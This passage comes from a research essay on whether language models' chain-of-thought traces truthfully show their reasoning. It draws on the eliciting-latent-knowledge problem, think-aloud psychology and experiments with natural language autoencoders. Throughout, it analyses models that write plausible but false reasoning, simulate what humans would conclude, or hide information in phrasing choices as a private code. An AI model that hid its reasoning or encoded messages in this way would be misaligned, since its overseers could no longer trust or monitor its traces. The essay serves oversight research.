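If this is right, thinking aloud should not affect performance, but explaining should. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this prediction in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), which pools 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke as they worked to people who worked in silence. The effect of thinking aloud on performance was r = −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. Talking of any kind tended to slow people down. *From Plausible to Actionable* raises the same possibility for language models, that asking a model for an explanation may influence its decision.

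Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they picked the better of two gambles. Ericsson and Simon's theory allowed for the loss in addition, which strains memory, but not for the gain with gambles. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe another exception, in which older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a test of visual patterns, while younger adults gained nothing.

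Russo and colleagues also collected retrospective reports immediately after each problem. On the addition problems, students who reported while working made an average of 10.1 statements. Those who reported afterwards with only their answer in view made 7.6, which suggests forgetting, while those who could see the original numbers again made 13.3. Some of the extra statements may describe real steps that students were too busy to mention while working, but Russo and colleagues suspect fabrication, since a familiar procedure is easy to reconstruct by looking at the problem. Claude also had the numbers in view when it described carrying the 1.

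### Speech and paper

A chain of thought is like thinking aloud, and an after-the-fact report is like retrospection, in timing but mostly not in causation. A person multiplying 24 by 36 has 144 in mind before saying it, and would have it in mind even if they kept quiet. The near-zero effect in the meta-analysis suggests this, since people perform about the same whether or not they speak. Psychologists want this result because they want a record of undisturbed thought. In a language model, the same result would suggest that the trace didn't help produce the answer. A spoken protocol is therefore trustworthy partly because the thinking does not depend on it, whereas the particular reason to trust a trace would be that it helps cause the answer.

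Russo and colleagues cite evidence that people do simple arithmetic better when they hear their own partial results, presumably because the sound helps keep them in memory. But written working is a closer human parallel to a trace than speech is. Most people could not multiply two six-digit numbers without paper, and with paper they read back each partial product before adding it in. According to Ericsson and Simon, many scientists regard writing as the most effective way to develop their thinking, because they can criticise and revise what they have written.

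People aren't always candid on paper, however. In their earlier article, Ericsson and Simon mention a creativity test in which written answers differed markedly in number and character from spoken ones, apparently because writing led people to evaluate and censor their ideas. Written working can also come after the answer, as when a pupil does a sum in her head and then fills in the steps because the teacher wants to see them. Her page can look exactly like that of a classmate who needed every line. The teacher could tell them apart only by changing a number halfway through and seeing whose total changed.

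## Whether the human-simulator argument applies to a chain of thought

The argument that a reporter may turn out to be a human simulator depends on how people train it and on what its answers affect. It has four premises, though Christiano and colleagues do not set them out as a list:

1. Training pushes the text to match what people say or approve of.
2. Honest text and simulated text score equally well in training.
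3. The text has no other effect on the training score.
4. Simulating a person is at least as easy to learn as translating what the model knows.

In ELK, all four premises can be true at once, and then nothing in the score favours the direct translator. A chain of thought has a different history and a different place in the computation, so each premise needs checking again.

### Text that begins as imitation

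Traces largely begin as an imitation of people, because of pretraining and fine-tuning. In 2021, before reasoning models existed, Christiano and colleagues raised a related doubt about language models. They thought large models might do some of their thinking in ways quite alien to people, and might become harder to understand as they passed human ability. It would then be increasingly unclear whether the models were "using words to directly explain their own beliefs" or only predicting what a human would say.

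Some of what looks like planning in a trace can come from imitation. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a synthetic set of school word problems in which a program can check every step of the working. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities the question needs, and took this as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on correct working that included unneeded quantities, the models calculated many more unneeded quantities too. The earlier models had probably learned to leave these out at least partly by imitating their training examples.

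Copying how people reason is different from copying what they conclude. The human simulator in ELK takes the finished footage and outputs what a person would conclude from it. A model that imitates someone multiplying 23 by 18 has to write the partial products, and if it follows the procedure correctly it gets 414, regardless of what anyone believes. Once developers reward correct answers, the model is also no longer trained only to imitate.

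### What a false step costs

The premise that the text has no other effect on the score fails whenever the answer depends on the text. The sum over traces shows how. Write R(x, c) for the chance of a correct answer to question x after trace c. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

J(x) = Σ P(c | x) × R(x, c), summing over all traces c.

Training can raise J by improving the answers that follow a given trace, or by making the more helpful traces more likely. In the invented theatre example, the model answers correctly with probability 0.95 after writing 414 and 0.20 after writing the wrong product. If it writes 414 with probability q, then

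J = 0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.75q.

For the question about gold, J = 0.96 + 0.01q, so raising q from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.001 to accuracy, compared with 0.075 on the theatre question. A reporter's score in ELK has no term that depends on q.

This makes honest and simulated text less likely to score equally. Suppose that people tend to believe something false about a certain kind of problem and the model has learned the truth. A trace containing the popular belief, followed by an answer that relies on it, will score lower than a trace containing the truth. This requires a way of checking answers that doesn't depend on the popular belief, such as running code against tests or waiting for the real footage. If the reward is the approval of a person who shares the false belief, the correct answer will score lower.

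Even with perfect checking, a reward based only on the answer can't distinguish between two traces that reach the same answer. In one of Puduppully and colleagues' examples, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the gut). Arithmetic in iGSM wraps round after 22, so the total number of organs in each manatee, 21 + 18 = 39, becomes 16. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the 18, instead of the number of salivary glands, also gets 16. The step makes no sense, but the reward doesn't penalise it. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from a model trained only on valid working came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no errors in syntax or arithmetic and went wrong only by combining the wrong quantities.

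Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a larger gap between useful text and true text. They trained models of half a billion parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each model first wrote out the steps of a standard search algorithm and then listed the moves. Some models learned from search records from other mazes, so their traces had no connection with the maze they were solving. These models did about as well as models trained on the right records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning then raised the models' accuracy but did not consistently make their traces more valid, and in some cases validity fell.

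Mazes may exaggerate the effect. The answer is a long list of moves, which the model writes one at a time and reads back, so it may be able to do much of the computation while writing the answer. Still, the result shows that we can't infer that what a model writes is true just because the model does better when it writes.

### Room to do the work elsewhere

In ELK, simulation can be easier than translation when the predictor's model of the world is much larger than the human's. The reporter might not have to learn how people think, since a predictor that forecasts footage of people already has some model of them that the reporter can reuse. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for the computation they use, because a direct translator could look up what the predictor had already computed, while a simulator would have to reason through the human's whole model of the world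 to answer one question. They concluded that the penalty would fail if reasoning in human terms took little enough computation.

Simulating a person's reasoning takes different computation in a trace than in a report written after the answer. A model that writes down a person's false belief and still answers correctly has to do the real calculation somewhere else, produce the plausible text, and keep that text from making the answer wrong. This requires spare capacity in its forward passes. If the problem is too long for the model to solve without writing, it lacks that capacity, and a trace that only simulates a mistaken person will lead to a wrong answer.

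Puduppully and colleagues came close to measuring this capacity. They trained some models on traces taken from unrelated problems, so the text was no help in working out the answer and any calculation had to happen elsewhere. They trained other models on traces with some of the tokens shuffled. The table gives the share of correct answers by the number of operations a problem needs. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

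| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems. Small models with unrelated traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations and between 82% and 96% of those with five to seven, but only 30% of those with eleven. At fifteen operations, they did little better than answering zero every time.

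The shuffled traces complicate this, because with 10% shuffling accuracy hardly changed even though no trace passed the checker. The models evidently needed something in the text, but did not need it in an order that formed a valid derivation. With heavier shuffling, the models did much worse.

These models had only 124 million parameters. A frontier model is far larger and can presumably do much more reasoning before it needs to write anything relevant. The figures may also overstate what the small models could do without text, because even irrelevant tokens give a model extra forward passes. A model could also, in principle, hide its reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could pass information to another AI through its choice of phrasing.

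### Steps the answer does not need

All four premises can be true of a decorative step at once. Its form comes from human text, and a true version and a false version lead to the same answer, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The model can also get the answer without the step.

Many steps may be like this on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to read the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from their internal activations while the models were still reasoning. On recall questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they could read the answer from the activations far earlier than from the text. Stopping the model once the answer was clear saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU, with similar accuracy, and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult, multi-step science questions. Whatever the model writes after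 its answer is clear from the activations is close to an after-the-fact report, even though it comes before the model states its answer.

That does not make the later text false or insincere. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the activations showed a large shift in what the model believed. On an easy question, a person would usually write something true anyway, such as that gold has 79 protons. The worrying case is a fact that the model works out easily but people get wrong. The model can then write the popular mistake without affecting its answer, because the answer never relied on that line.

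### A SmartVault that writes before it forecasts

The SmartVault's predictor could be a model that reads the earlier footage and the proposed actions, writes notes, and then forecasts the coming footage while able to read those notes. Training compares the forecast with what the camera later records, and nobody grades the notes. The Alignment Research Center imagines a robber who blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. If the screen goes up between two frames, someone watching the footage cannot notice.

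A human simulator that answered after the forecast was finished would use it to report that the diamond was safe. A predictor that has to write its reasoning before the forecast could write what a viewer would conclude only by first predicting the footage internally, which again takes spare capacity.

Suppose the film is a ten-minute loop that the robber recorded at noon. The real room darkens in the evening, but the film still shows noon light. To get the evening frames right, the predictor has to account for the screen, what the film shows and when it started. If it can't carry all this through its forward passes, it has to write some of it down, perhaps as "from 14:10 the camera sees a screen playing a ten-minute film of the room", and an owner who read that would reject the plan.

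The diamond is another matter. Let s stand for the facts about the screen and its film, d for whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and f for the footage. As long as the screen stays up,

P(f | s, d) = P(f | s).

Once the notes give s, adding d cannot improve the forecast. The score is the same whether the model writes that the diamond was stolen, writes that it is safe, or leaves it out. If the model does mention the diamond, what it writes will depend on habits learned from human text. In this story those habits would probably give the right answer, since anyone who had just described a robber hiding the room behind a screen would assume that the diamond was gone. With a subtler plan that people misunderstand, the same habits would give the wrong answer.

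The predictor may not know what happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues say one sign that a model knows a fact is that the fact matters to its loss. If nothing behind the screen ever affects a frame, the predictor may never work out the diamond's fate, and a direct translator would have nothing to report either. They also mention a fake screen that later rips. If the camera will see an empty pedestal through the tear, the forecast depends on the theft, and the notes may have to record it. ELK's problem is clearest between these two cases, where the predictor keeps track of the diamond because diamonds often matter to footage, but the tracking is easy enough to do without writing.

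The notes may not even describe the screen as a screen. The note "From 14:10 the picture repeats every ten minutes" supports the same forecast without mentioning a screen or a robber. *ELK Proposal*, a plan to have the predictor do part of its thinking in a simulated human mind, has a similar counterexample, in which the predictor passes on useful imaginary camera feeds and leaves out the diamond.

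In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber tampers with the camera first, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. A predictor could work out that the footage will look normal before working out whether there will be a theft. It could write down that conclusion, predict footage of an ordinary room, and be correct about every frame.

### What the task needs and what people ask

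To be useful, a chain of thought must contain the facts the task needs, but these may not be the facts people want to ask about. The reward for writing a fact is how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. When the screen is intact, writing whether the diamond is behind it earns no reward, though that is almost all the owners care about.

The same gap can appear in ordinary work. Suppose a model has to make a failing software test pass. It may have to write down which function returns the wrong value and which line to change. The test result doesn't depend on whether the change solves the customer's problem, so the model can finish without writing about that problem, or can write a reassuring sentence about it that it never uses.

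Christiano and colleagues say they mainly care about the causal history behind a good-looking outcome, such as whether a camera is showing a healthy person, an actor, or a moving picture of a person. A task that rewards the outcome requires a model to keep track of that history only where it changes the outcome. For example, a model that has to disable a camera through a long series of dependent steps must keep track of those steps, and will probably need to write some of them down. But if a plan disables the camera as a side effect, the model may have no reason to mention it.

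### Reasoning like a person and acting on it

A trace can simulate human reasoning and still determine the answer. For example, like an ordinary guard, the predictor might write that nobody can reach the camera without passing two locked doors, and so forecast an undisturbed room. Its activations may also register a way in through the ceiling, but the forecast doesn't use this information. The trace therefore shows what the forecast is based on. With a human simulator in ELK, the forecast does use the predictor's knowledge of the tampering, but the report leaves it out.

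One recent result looks like a mild version of this. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on tasks about the individual characters in a string, including recognising palindromes. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.952 when it answered directly and 0.886 when it reasoned first. Presumably, its written reasoning led it to wrong answers on some questions it would otherwise have got right. The paper attributes the drop to variations in format that the traces add, which do more harm than good on tasks the model can nearly always do. Another model, Gemma4-31B, scored almost the same either way on the character tasks it had nearly mastered, which suggests that its reasoning there had little effect on its answers.

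Someone reading the guard-like notes can predict the forecast and see what is wrong with it, but can't learn from them everything the model has learned about the building. That may not matter much for judging this forecast, since the model didn't use its knowledge about the ceiling to make it. It would matter if the model used that knowledge in its next answer.

Further training would tend to close the gap, because the forecast is wrong and the model already has what it needs to make a better one. The model might learn to write about the ceiling, or it might learn to use the ceiling directly in its forecast while its notes still discuss locked doors. Both give the same forecast and the same score. In the second case, the trace states a false belief and no longer shows the basis of the forecast. The more the model can do without writing, the easier this second solution should be to learn.

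### How much of the worry carries over

The best reason to think the ELK problem applies to chains of thought is that it concerns facts that don't affect the score. Putting the text before the answer encourages accuracy about a fact only if getting that fact wrong would lower the score, so it doesn't help with the diamond behind the screen. The maze results also show that writing text that is false by any ordinary reading can help a model. The problem gets worse as models become more capable, because a model that can do more in its forward passes needs to write down less of the information it has.

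On the other side, a reporter can simulate a human without losing accuracy, while a trace that misstates a necessary step makes the forecast less accurate. Tampering that should alarm the owners also tends to be part of what produces the footage, so the forecast is likely to depend on it. People can test this dependence by editing the trace, which they cannot do with a reporter's answer. Finally, Christiano and colleagues sought a method that works in the worst case, and counted any plausible counterexample as a failure. A trace can fail that standard and still be informative about most hard problems.

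The second case seems stronger for the screen and the first for the diamond, although both facts belong to the same robbery and the same set of notes. So evidence that a forecast depends on the notes as a whole can't settle whether to believe a particular line. The owners could try to make the diamond matter by having the predictor also forecast another quantity, such as the reading on a scale under the pedestal. The predictor might then have to write down that the robber took the diamond, unless the robber left something equally heavy in its place.

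## Earlier proposals to make the report useful to the predictor

In 2021 and 2022, people working on ELK were already trying to make the diamond matter to the forecast. They looked for ways to train a reporter so that something would go wrong if its answers were false. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions in January and February 2022 and gave prizes to 32 of the 197 proposals it received. A prize meant that an idea survived the objections already on the center's list. The center then found a new objection to each main family of proposals.

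### Reading early in the computation

One idea restricts what the reporter reads without giving its answer any new influence. If the predictor works out facts one after another, it produces the finished footage last. The human simulator needs that footage, while the direct translator needs only the variables that represent the diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising a reporter for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads, so that reading late, or "downstream", variables brings a larger penalty. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read the raw inputs with little penalty and redo the predictor's work itself.

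The penalty works well when a robber's fake screen rips long after the theft. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the camera will ever show a clue.

The proposal fails against a robber who steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell, because the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what happens to the diamond. A reporter under pressure to stop early can learn to answer "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. Training may favour this shortcut if it ever saves computation on the training examples.

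Some contest entries tried to block the shortcut by letting the reporter read only a small, fixed set of variables for each question. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences in an internal language, with no fixed place for facts about diamonds. The reporter would then have to search for the right sentence, and a reporter that can choose what to read can take the shortcut again.

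"Upstream" in this proposal describes where in the network the reporter reads from, so a reporter could read the earliest variables and still have no effect on the forecast. A trace that affects the answer is causally upstream of it, even if the model wrote the trace using results from its last layer.

### Answers that help a second AI

A larger group of entries proposed training a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did well. The most common task was to guess the predictor's activations. The direct translator's answers contain information that the footage lacks, such as whether a perfectly hidden theft took place. Rewarding answers just for varying isn't enough, because a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed and pick any story that fits the footage, but random stories should be little help to the second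 AI.

Using a human reader instead would not work. The human simulator already has access to all of the predicted footage, and its answers describe a world that works the way people expect. A person who forecasts the footage from those answers will do well, perhaps better than they would from true answers.

An AI reader can learn a code, which may be as simple as a choice between two phrasings. Twenty such choices can distinguish about a million states. Restricting the reporter to "yes" and "no" doesn't prevent a code, because the reporter can give either answer whenever people don't know the truth. If the true answer to some kind of question is "no" 95% of the time, an honest answer carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, while a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often carries a full bit, so the reward favours the code.

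Entrants responded by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter would have to hide its code in a complete and coherent story. The Alignment Research Center replied that some parts of a story are free to vary. For example, nothing in the vault depends on what is happening on the far side of the moon. People could avoid asking about the moon, but when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open many facts about the vault, including whether anyone tampered with the camera. The reporter might use its answer to that question to transmit something else. These entries won prizes because such a code may be hard to compute, and the center treated its feasibility as a substantial extra assumption.

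Two entries came closer to a chain of thought. In *ELK contest submission*, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar proposed making the model rely on the reporter's output for its predictions. A human simulator would pass on less of the model's information than a direct translator would, so the predictions should be worse. In *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, the reporter writes notes that are useful to the model itself. Its author agreed that the biggest flaw was that the model could hide information in human-sounding speech.

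### Text trained to rebuild activations

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together in a system much like the most common contest design. One, the writer, receives an activation h from the model under study and describes it in a short text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only z and produces a guess, AR(z), at h. Training tries to minimise the squared distance between h and AR(z). The guesses capture 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in activations, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

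This objective doesn't require z to be readable, so the researchers start both models on summaries of text written by Claude and add a penalty during training that helps keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. With the summaries, the researchers found little sign that the descriptions had become a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers still think enough training would probably produce a code.

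False claims are a more immediate problem, because they can still help the reconstructor. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the writer falsely named a chronicle that the passage did not mention, which still pointed the reconstructor to the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Deleting true claims hurt it most, though the differences were noisy.

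*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a direct test of whether useful descriptions have to be true. The researchers trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the usual way. For a second autoencoder, they asked Claude to write starting descriptions in which every statement was false.

| Starting descriptions | Final reconstruction score | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
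|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders were almost equally useful to their reconstructors, even though one made about ten times as many plausible claims. This may be partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to write falsehoods, and the last word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word scored 0.67. The remaining paragraphs contributed little, so they could be wrong without making reconstruction much worse.

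This was a small model with small autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about a passage's theme were plausible 64% of the time, and its claims about details were plausible 24% of the time. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested what a reader can learn from the autoencoder's descriptions. A judge model had to pick out a true account of a conversation from near-copies with one or two details changed. Scores run from 0% for a judge given shuffled evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when given the description, and between 92% and 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better for telling which conversation an activation came from.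 A private language between the writer and reconstructor does not explain the failure for Qwen, because a reconstructor that had never trained with the writer worked just as well with its descriptions. The training had never rewarded the writer for ruling out a false account that resembled the true one.

These descriptions can still reveal things that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. But longer training did not reliably help. After the first 100 of 500 rounds, reconstruction kept improving while scores on the book's period fell.

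Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by rewarding true ones near the end of training. When they used that reward throughout, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The reward also depends on a judge that can check claims against the text, while ELK is about claims that nobody can check.

### Thinking through a simulated human

Alex Turner's *ELK Proposal* requires the predictor to use a simulation of the person who labels the training data, so that part of its computation happens in human terms. The predictor runs for a fixed number of steps. Partway through, an encoder translates its state into the simulated person's beliefs, the simulated person thinks for a while, and a decoder translates the result back. When the predictor finishes, the encoder translates its state again, and a reporter reads the answer from the simulated person's mind. Training adjusts everything except the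 simulated person, and rewards both good forecasts and correct answers to the labelled questions.

Suppose the predictor has 100 steps and the simulated person gets 40 of them. An encoder that passes on only what a viewer would believe about the finished footage wastes those 40 steps, since the predictor must already have worked out the footage. An honest encoder lets the person do some thinking that is useful to the predictor. Turner also considered an encoder that is honest during the forecast and switches to simulating a viewer when the questions come. To prevent this, he would randomly vary when the handover happens and how long the person thinks, so that the encoder could not tell forecasting from question answering.

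Evan Hubinger found a counterexample in which the encoder works out what imaginary extra cameras would show and gives that footage to the simulated person. In the training cases, the footage shows the room accurately, so the person's thinking is about as useful as it would be with an honest translation. But a clever enough theft would not show up on the imaginary cameras either. The encoder would then correctly describe what the cameras would show, and the person would conclude that the diamond was safe even though the predictor contained the information that it was gone.

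A commenter on the proposal raised the more basic doubt that training might use the simulated person as a "reservoir", a fixed network that responds to its inputs in complicated ways. A trained decoder can use those responses for any kind of computation, so the person's beliefs would not need to describe the vault at all. Turner agreed that this would happen with the design as it stood. He thought it 90% likely that every simple design of this type would have counterexamples.

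The Alignment Research Center described a similar plan, in which the predictor uses an AI that reasons in human terms as a subroutine. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, it could give the assistant a description of an imaginary room where a computer is running that calculation and everything that happens next depends on the result. The assistant has to do the calculation to predict what happens in the room. The predictor gets the help it needs, but the assistant's picture of the world has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

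### Using answers to change the predictor

Abram Demski's prize-winning entry uses the reporter to define experiments on the predictor. Someone asks whether the diamond is on its pedestal, and the reporter says yes. The training procedure then finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that changes the reporter's answer to no, reruns the later parts of the computation, and asks more questions. A person judges whether the new answers make sense together.

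With a direct translator, the change should remove the diamond from the predictor's model of the room, and the consequences of its absence should follow. A human simulator should do worse, because it works backwards from the footage. Changing the footage to show an empty pedestal would also change its account of earlier events, such as whether anyone broke in.

The center's counterexample is a reporter that treats one small part of the computation as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a viewer. If the signal has been altered, the reporter reads the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is not on the pedestal", and simulates a person answering under that supposition. The smallest effective change is now to alter the signal. The answers are consistent with one another, but the diamond in the predictor's model is unchanged.

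This trick works because people judge the experiment by asking the reporter more questions, but they could look at the predictor's behaviour instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something like this with Claude Opus 4.6, which was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, but it changed the poem itself, which a reporter that only adjusted its own answers could not have done.

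Editing a chain of thought needs no reconstructor.

### What a useful text can leave out

These counterexamples all involve text that is useful to the predictor but doesn't give people the truth. Denamganaï proves a general version of this for autoencoders. With any writer and reconstructor, if the writer swaps the words "safe" and "stolen" in everything it produces and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts, every reconstruction and its score stay the same. But a person who reads the text now takes it to mean the opposite of what it meant before. So no reconstruction score can show that the words mean what people take them to mean.

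The same argument applies to a trace when training rewards only the answer. If a model writes with the words swapped and also reads them that way, its answers don't change. The reward therefore doesn't favor plain English over the swapped version, even when the answer depends on every word. That dependence shows that the model gets information from the text, but not that a person would get the same information.

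### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case. This is a demanding standard, but they worried that a method suited to AI at about human level might stop working soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought worst cases might be easier to study, because researchers can examine many methods on paper in the time it takes to build one.

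The worst case is a reasonable standard for a permanent solution, but a poor guide to how often something will go wrong. A counterexample shows that a dishonest reporter could score well, but it doesn't show that training would usually find one. The center expected a mixed result from at least one family of proposals, in which an AI compresses the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. The center thought the best compressor would in practice translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

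Many of the counterexamples also assume that training can shape the encoder into whatever works best, but an ordinary trace starts out as an imitation of human writing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, quote the basic argument from earlier work that a model learning to predict human text has to use words roughly as people do to predict it accurately. If later training puts only weak pressure on the model to use words differently, the words should keep most of their meaning.

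They add that in later training no gradient passes back through the choice of each token. If the model passed itself a list of numbers instead, training could calculate how to adjust each number slightly to help the next pass, and after many adjustments the numbers might mean nothing to a person. With sampled tokens, training can only make texts the model already writes more or less likely, so it mostly searches among texts derived from human writing.

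### How much the starting point helps

A toy calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that a model must use its notes to tell itself whether the diamond is safe or stolen. Let u be the chance that it swaps the two words when writing, and v the chance that it swaps them when reading. The message gets through if it swaps both times or neither time, so the chance of success is

uv + (1 − u)(1 − v).

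Plain English (u = v = 0) and a complete private code (u = v = 1) both succeed every time. A model that learned from human text starts near plain English, say at u = v = 0.1, where it succeeds 82% of the time. If its writing drifts to u = 0.2 while its reading stays the same, success falls to 74%, and training will push the writing back. To reach the private code, the model would have to change its writing and reading together, and it would do worse along the way.

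Suppose that the code instead uses "big" and "large" in a description of the room. Neither word is already associated with the diamond, so u and v both start at 0.5 and the message is understood correctly half the time. If both drift by chance to 0.6, success rises to 52%, and further drift in the same direction raises it more. There is therefore no barrier to a code that uses the free details the Alignment Research Center was worried about. Real training is much noisier, and a gain of two percentage points might never take hold. Even so, human language protects the established meanings of words much better than the arbitrary choices between them.

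The point about gradients is weaker than it appears, because it also applies to autoencoders. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the writer's parameters affect the error only through the descriptions it samples, so researchers train it with reinforcement learning. Its descriptions also start from ordinary language and mostly stay readable, but they still contain many false claims. In the experiment with Qwen, ordinary training cut the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6% without any gradient passing through the words.

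A trace differs from these descriptions in what training rewards. An autoencoder is rewarded for encoding an activation in words, and Sheffield and colleagues do not count its text as readable if training has strongly optimised it for that purpose. A reasoning model is rewarded for a correct answer, so training puts less pressure on it to turn words into a code for its internal state. False steps in the trace can also make the answer wrong. But Sheffield and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can make a trace illegible in practice, so starting in human language does not guarantee that a trace stays readable.

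The center considered a related hope, that a reporter which starts honest will stay honest because each update to it is small. Entrants proposed training a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors, adapting each reporter from the one before. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, quite different way of forecasting. Even if the predictor gives the new method little weight at first, a direct translator must immediately be able to translate all of it. A human simulator may be simpler to add. The reporter could then translate what the predictor learned by the old method and simulate human answers about the rest.

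Something similar could happen with traces. A model learns words for screens, cameras and theft from human text, and is unlikely to change their meanings. But if reinforcement learning teaches it a forecasting method that no person has described, there may be no existing words for that method. The model might describe the method in a roundabout way, give old words new meanings, or use the method without mentioning it and keep writing familiar explanations.

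So the reply is fairly good evidence against an entirely private language in current traces, and weaker evidence against codes in free details. It offers much less protection against ordinary false statements, which need no code. If the predictor writes in its notes that the diamond is safe, the notes' origin in human language is a good reason to think that "safe" has its usual meaning, but a much weaker reason to think that the statement is true.

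## What a model cannot work out without writing it down

A model has the least freedom over its notes when it needs them to reach the answer. The vault's predictor could write that the diamond was safe and still get the footage right, because the forecast didn't use that line. But if a forecast takes more consecutive steps than fit into one forward pass, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. This follows from the architecture of a standard transformer, so it holds however developers train the model.

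### The way back to the bottom

The activations in a 60-layer transformer form a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. A longer prompt adds columns but no layers. Korbak and colleagues point out that results only move up the grid. A result that first appears at layer 40 can therefore affect only layers 41 to 60, even in later columns, until the model writes it out as a token.

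Each written token gives the model another 60 layers of computation, so 500 tokens allow up to 30,000 layers in sequence, provided that each token depends on the ones before it. But with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, while the activations at a single token position consist of thousands of numbers, so most of what the model computes in a pass never gets back to the first layer.

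### Circuits and written steps

Complexity theorists study limits of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path, so it measures how many steps must happen in sequence when all others can run in parallel. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant however long the input is. The number of gates in these circuits may grow polynomially with the input length, and the circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

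In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from an earlier result that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, then examine what it gains by writing first. One test case is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states whose next state depends on its current state and the symbol it reads. Five cups in a row can be treated as a finite automaton. Their 120 possible arrangements are the states, and instructions such as "swap the first and third" are the symbols.

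| Tokens written first, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, so not every finite automaton | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, so not whether one-way links connect two points in a network | L ≠ NL |
| About n | Any finite automaton | None |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | None |

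L contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only as log n, and NL is a version of L that allows lucky guesses. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The two positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slight generalisation of the usual normalisation step.

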